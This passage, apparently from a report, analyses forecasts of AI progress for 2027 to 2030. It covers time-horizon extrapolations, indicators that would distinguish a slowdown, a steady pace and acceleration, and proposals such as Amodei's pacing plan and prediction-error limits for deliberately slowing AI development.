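Models also make mistakes on questions that are trivial to check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the same five models averaged 86% when scored on whether they got a whole group right consistently over repeated tries.

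The researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models from spring 2026 had got wrong at least once. The scores therefore measure models on their weak points, and would be higher on a random selection of easy questions. Models had also made significant progress on the exam in the previous six months, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

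Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. Every question has a definite answer, so a lack of suitable judges can't explain these failures. Patel's point that models have seen too little good visual data fits them better. That weakness may be easier to fix than poor judgement. Claude 3.7 was terrible at Pokémon in early 2025, but in 2026 Claude Fable 5 finished one of the games in 50 hours using only the screen images, about as well as a person. This evidence comes from a game, though, which is easy to replay.

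### A widening gap without a stall

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they call AI a transformative technology. But they think how fast it affects society will be determined by how fast people and organisations change. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

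Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but each one still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They treat the pace of AI's effects as something people can change, and ask how regulators and researchers could make the trials faster, for instance by doing more of the testing on computers.

The gap between checkable and open-ended work can grow even if progress on neither slows down. Suppose the length of checkable tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, and the length of open-ended tasks doubles every eight. After two years, AI can complete checkable tasks 64 times as long as before and open-ended tasks 8 times as long. The ratio between the two has grown eightfold, but an eightfold gain on open-ended tasks in two years is still very fast.

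The evidence that the gap exists is much stronger than the evidence that it is growing. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's new open-ended tasks, but he said researchers need to do much more work to understand why. His team's main evidence, the rejection of AI agents' work on two research questions, comes from a single test, so it can't show a trend, though the team plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models. Naam's comparison covers only a few months, and METR's earlier data suggested that models were improving at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks.

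A lasting gap could still slow AI progress generally by reducing revenue. In a scenario described by 80,000 Hours, customers would have less reason to pay for better models once AI had automated the checkable work, and free models would catch up with the best ones and push down prices. Investors would then put less money into research and chips, and progress would slow even at tasks where models could still improve. For this to happen, AI would still have to be unable to do open-ended work after it had automated the checkable work. Results from GDPval and Metaculus make that less likely, because some work that seemed to depend on human judgement has turned out to need less of it or to be easier to practise.

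## What the forecasts predict for 2027 to 2030 and what would tell them apart

Forecasters who agree about the pace of AI progress can still give very different dates, because they are often predicting different events. For example, AI might take over AI research years before it could do every office job. Forecasts of distant events also take a long time to test, so it helps to work out what each view predicts for the next two years.

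### What each forecast counts as arrival

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A higher milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, reached when the company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The highest is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task.

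Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

Other forecasters who expect rapid progress are a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. According to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark now thinks AI that can fully improve itself is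 more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

Benjamin Todd's guide for 80,000 Hours divides the future into three scenarios and assumes no major pause. He gives a 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects within the next few years, and a 30% chance that progress will start to slow around 2029 but AI will still have those effects before 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything else, including decades in which AI automates clearly defined tasks but does not master loosely defined, long-term work. Todd says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so the difference between 40% and 30% means little.

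*The case for multidecade AI timelines* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives the longest of these forecasts. Its author, Ege Erdil, thought AGI was about 30 years away because AI still lacked several important abilities and better software could not keep speeding up progress without much more compute. He still expected AI to transform society eventually. Todd calls this probably the most influential argument against AGI arriving soon. Erdil wrote it before the advances of 2026 and may have changed his estimate since.

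| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Lifland's median was about 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 | – |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | – |
| Clark | AI that can fully improve itself | More likely 2027 | More likely 2028 |
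| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | 2031 |
| 80,000 Hours | AI with transformative effects | 40% within a few years, 70% before 2036 | – |
| Erdil, in 2025 | AGI | About 30 years away | – |

Todd also reviewed forecasts from different groups of experts and found that every group had brought its dates for AGI forward sharply in recent years. Even many sceptics now expect it within 20 years. But nobody will know for years which of these forecasts were right. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes a more useful survey, which asked LEAP, a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and successful forecasters, about METR's time horizon as well as AGI. Researchers can therefore check whether members who expect AGI late also underestimate progress over the next year.

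### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. FutureSearch, which helped write the group's original forecast, reports that during 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman coder slipped to 2029 and Eli Lifland's to about 2032. Kokotajlo attributed the change to better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. In early 2026 he moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecast dates changed little in August, then moved much closer in November.

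METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change in November. Its figures implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Either AI was speeding up research much more than the group had expected, or METR's estimate was too high.

METR's figures also allow for a much smaller effect. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3-fold to threefold implies an AI effect of 1.2-fold to 2.6-fold. At the low end, progress would be close to what the group had expected, and there would be little reason to move the date by several years.

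Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of the methods depend on METR's findings or on what Anthropic says about its own staff and models, so these methods could all be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the most extreme predictions are outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, and that most of these people think such risks are a few years away.

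Some of the shift towards earlier dates is a reasonable correction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts from the previous 18 months had been too low. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. If Clark's forecast is off by the same factor, what Clark expects by the end of 2027 could take until early 2030.

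### Why 2028 to 2032 could be decisive

Todd argues that AGI is most likely to arrive while the inputs to AI research are growing fastest. Each increase in compute lets developers train models and test ideas that they couldn't before. If compute grows more slowly after about 2030, developers will reach new levels of compute less often, so the chance of achieving AGI in any one year will fall.

For example, suppose that AGI requires somewhere between 1 and 6,561 times today's compute, and that each doubling in this range is equally likely to be the one that reaches AGI. If compute triples every year, it grows 81-fold in four years, which covers half the doublings. If growth then falls to 56% a year, as it might when chip factories become the limit, the next 81-fold increase takes almost ten years. The cumulative chance of reaching AGI rises by an average of 12.5 percentage points a year in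 the first period and about 5 in the second.

The supply of researchers has a similar limit. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. If it kept growing tenfold every four years, it would employ 300,000 people by 2033. Not all of them do research, but if each discovery takes more work than the last, the number of researchers must also keep growing to sustain the pace of progress. Todd thinks the research workforce can easily keep growing until 2030 but will probably grow more slowly after that, unless AI can replace researchers by then. He estimates that if growth in both compute and the workforce slowed dramatically, two years of progress would take five to seven years.

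AI could prevent this slowdown by earning enough to pay for the next round of chip factories and power plants, or by doing enough research to make up for the shortage of people. Todd expects 2028 to 2032 to show whether either happens in time.

The argument is stronger for compute than for AGI. Developers can predict how fast they will add chips, but nobody knows whether AGI requires 10 times today's compute or a million times. If it requires far more than developers can reach by 2030, AGI won't be especially likely to arrive in the years before then. A new method for learning from experience could arrive in 2035 and run on the chips companies already have. Even if growth slows, companies will still be adding compute faster in the early 2030s than most industries have ever expanded. So if developers haven't reached AGI by 2032, an early date would be less likely, but that would not mean AI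 had stalled.

### Dates from the time horizon

Todd estimates that in September 2026 the best models could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% success. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed to reach month-long tasks is

log<sub>2</sub>(167 / 3) = 5.8

The date depends on how long each doubling takes. The first row of the table below assumes that the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second row extends the pace since 2024, the third returns to roughly the pace before 2024, and the last assumes a larger slowdown. A year of work means 2,000 hours here.

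| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks | Horizon at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months, then 10% less each time | Early 2028 | Late 2028 | About 5,000 hours |
| 4 months | August 2028 | Late 2029 | About 320 hours |
| 7 months | Early 2030 | Early 2032 | About 43 hours |
| 12 months | Mid-2032 | Early 2036 | About 14 hours |

Forecasts of steady progress and of acceleration differ by only about five months on when AI could do month-long tasks, because most of the speed-up comes in the later doublings in task length. For year-long tasks, they differ by more than a year. A slowdown would be visible sooner than an acceleration, since returning to a seven-month doubling time would delay month-long tasks by about a year and a half.

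These dates are for a test score, and it is unclear what that score would mean for jobs or research. Todd thinks a model that can do month-long tasks on METR's tests may be nearly as productive as a human machine learning engineer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. A programmer with no help has a speed-up of 1, so they subtract 1 and extrapolate the growth of the remainder. They estimate a twofold speed-up in 2026. To reach a 20-fold speed-up in 2028, the remainder would have to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings, or one roughly every six months.

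That method needs reliable figures for the speed-up, and most available figures are people's estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, staff using a weaker model had reported half that. If research had sped up nearly 12 times, Anthropic's models would be improving much more than 1.9 times as fast.

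### Readings that would count against each view

Vague forecasts are hard to test, because someone who expects a slowdown can always say it will come later, and someone who expects acceleration can say it has begun where outsiders can't see it. The table below therefore gives the figures to expect by the end of 2028 if each view is right, with the figures that would count against it in brackets.

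| Indicator | Slowdown | Steady pace | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 80% success | Under 50 hours (over 200) | 200 to 500 hours (under 100 or over 1,000) | Over 1,000 hours (under 500) |
| Yearly growth in computing power of AI chips sold | Under 1.7-fold (2.5-fold or more) | About 2.5-fold (under 1.7-fold) | No firm prediction |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Under $300 billion (over $1 trillion) | $500 billion to $1.4 trillion (under $300 billion) | Over $1.4 trillion (under $500 billion) |
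| Time for efficiency at fixed compute to double | At least twice as long as in 2026 (no longer than in 2026) | About the same as in 2026 (half or twice as long) | Half as long as in 2026 or less (no shorter than in 2026) |
| AI's unaided work on open-ended research | Experts still reject most of it (they accept most of it) | Experts accept a growing share (no rise since 2026) | AI does most research at the leading companies (experts still reject most of it) |
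| Prediction error of OpenAI's base models on its own code | Above 0.73 (below 0.69) | About 0.69 (above 0.73 or below 0.65) | Below 0.65 (above 0.69) |

Most of these thresholds come from extending recent trends. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $105 billion in August 2026. It would reach about $530 billion at the end of 2028 if it doubled every year, and about $1.4 trillion if it tripled. The prediction error of OpenAI's base models fell by an average of about 5% a year between GPT-4 in 2023 and late 2026. Two more years at that rate would take it from 0.76 to 0.69.

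The efficiency row compares each reading with 2026 because estimates of the yearly gain range from twofold to fiftyfold. A researcher who uses the same method every time can detect a change in pace even if the method overestimates or underestimates the gain. This comparison is also the most direct test of the self-improvement loop. If AI is doing more of the research, efficiency should improve faster without a matching increase in chips.

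No single row can settle the question. Strong growth in chip sales would count against a slowdown caused by shortages, but sceptics who think AI can't master open-ended work could still be right. Revenue can also grow without any improvement in capability. The prediction error leaves out reinforcement learning, so a high error may only mean that OpenAI is using its compute elsewhere, though a very low error would be harder to dismiss.

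### Which signs would come early

Orders for chipmaking equipment should be the earliest sign of whether compute growth will slow. Because new factories take years to build, companies will have to place orders in 2027 for much of the extra capacity they want after 2030. If they don't, compute growth will probably slow even if AI revenue surges later.

AI companies can track efficiency and prediction error with every new model, so they could detect acceleration within months. Outsiders would see it only if the companies published their figures. A second METR study of Anthropic would also help tell the forecasts apart. If Anthropic's progress fell back towards its earlier rate in 2027, the AI Futures Project would lose its main reason for expecting a superhuman AI researcher that year. If progress rose from 1.9 times the earlier rate to three or four times, it would be much harder to argue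 that the first study's result came from Anthropic catching up with rivals.

The time horizon takes longer to distinguish the forecasts, because measurement error could still hide a change of pace after one year. After two years, a four-month doubling time would give a horizon six times as long as a seven-month one. But METR needs longer tasks to measure either result. Having people attempt 20 tasks of 320 hours once each would take 6,400 hours, more than three working years.

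Results from open-ended research will probably come last, because experts need time to judge a new idea and AI companies choose which successes to publish. Some narrower tests give results sooner. P-Zero Research's TasteVal, which NDTV describes, gives models eight tasks from AI development and scores how well they design experiments and interpret the results. Performance has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the baseline set by 24 human experts. Clark cites this as one reason for his earlier date. However, TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose a problem to work on, which may be the hardest part of research.

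Revenue can be measured quickly, but it takes longer to show which forecasts are right, because a company could make a breakthrough in AI research long before its customers reorganised their work around it. By the end of 2028, revenue should be enough to tell a severe slowdown from continued rapid growth, but it may be little help in judging whether AI research has started to accelerate.

### Proposals to slow AI development deliberately

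All these tests assume that developers are trying to advance as quickly as they can, which may not remain true. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed slowing down enough for safety research to keep up. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, then agree on limits with democratic governments, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian countries.

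Amodei thinks that delaying critical levels of capability by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At a four-month doubling time, a one-year delay would leave the time horizon at an eighth of what the trend predicts. Anyone looking only at test scores could easily mistake this delay for a technical slowdown.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump opposed it. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Representative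 Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Anthropic also announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that it will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt.

A single delay would affect the trend less than a wait repeated after every model. Starting one training run six weeks late would delay later progress by at most six weeks. With a four-month doubling time, this would lower the time horizon by about a fifth, too small a change for METR to detect. A 90-day wait after every model would slow each round of self-improvement. A 60-day round would take 150 days if all the work depended on the newest model. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could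 keep working with older models during the wait.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested another kind of limit. Each company would agree not to train a base model with a prediction error below a certain level until researchers had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that prediction error has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Such a limit would hardly have slowed OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, when most of its progress came from reinforcement learning.

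Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a simple version of this limit would help, but less than other proposals. One problem is that developers could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly. A limit would also make prediction error less useful for detecting a technical slowdown, since the error might level off only because companies were keeping to the limit.

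### Telling a chosen slowdown from a technical limit

The best way to distinguish a deliberate slowdown from a technical limit is to compare what companies put into research with what they get out. If developers choose to slow down, they use less compute or wait longer between models, but each experiment should be as productive as before. If they reach a technical limit, they keep spending as much or more and gain less from it.

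Tadepalli's formula for software progress gives a rough estimate of how much a company's choice to cut research compute should slow its progress. With an exponent of 0.45 for research compute, a company that halved that compute and changed nothing else would progress about 27% more slowly. If its progress slowed by 60%, the choice could explain only part of the slowdown.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic expects these numbers to change if companies coordinate on a slowdown. If compute for capability research fell before test scores flattened, that would suggest companies had chosen to slow down. A technical limit would be more likely if scores flattened while that compute kept growing.

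Outsiders would need to be able to verify the numbers, because a company that had stopped making progress could claim it had slowed down out of caution. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run or will see when the run starts. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing in October. As the article acknowledges, false statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so some delay probably happened. But the filing doesn't show how much the delay slowed research. Evaluators working inside the company could check this if it let them publish their findings.

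If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers that refused to do so would be the most obvious comparison, but they do not work independently. They learn from American models' outputs, published ideas and proven methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. An American slowdown would therefore probably slow Chinese progress too, even if there were no technical limit. If Chinese companies instead kept improving at the old pace and took the lead, that would be strong evidence that the American companies could have continued as well.

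A war or financial crisis would create a similar problem. Todd notes that a war over Taiwan would cut off new chips but might also lead governments to invest heavily in AI for military advantage. A financial crisis could delay the largest training runs by several years. In either case, chip deliveries or spending would fall before gains in test scores slowed, and researchers could still look for a technical limit by checking whether a given amount of compute produced as much progress as before.
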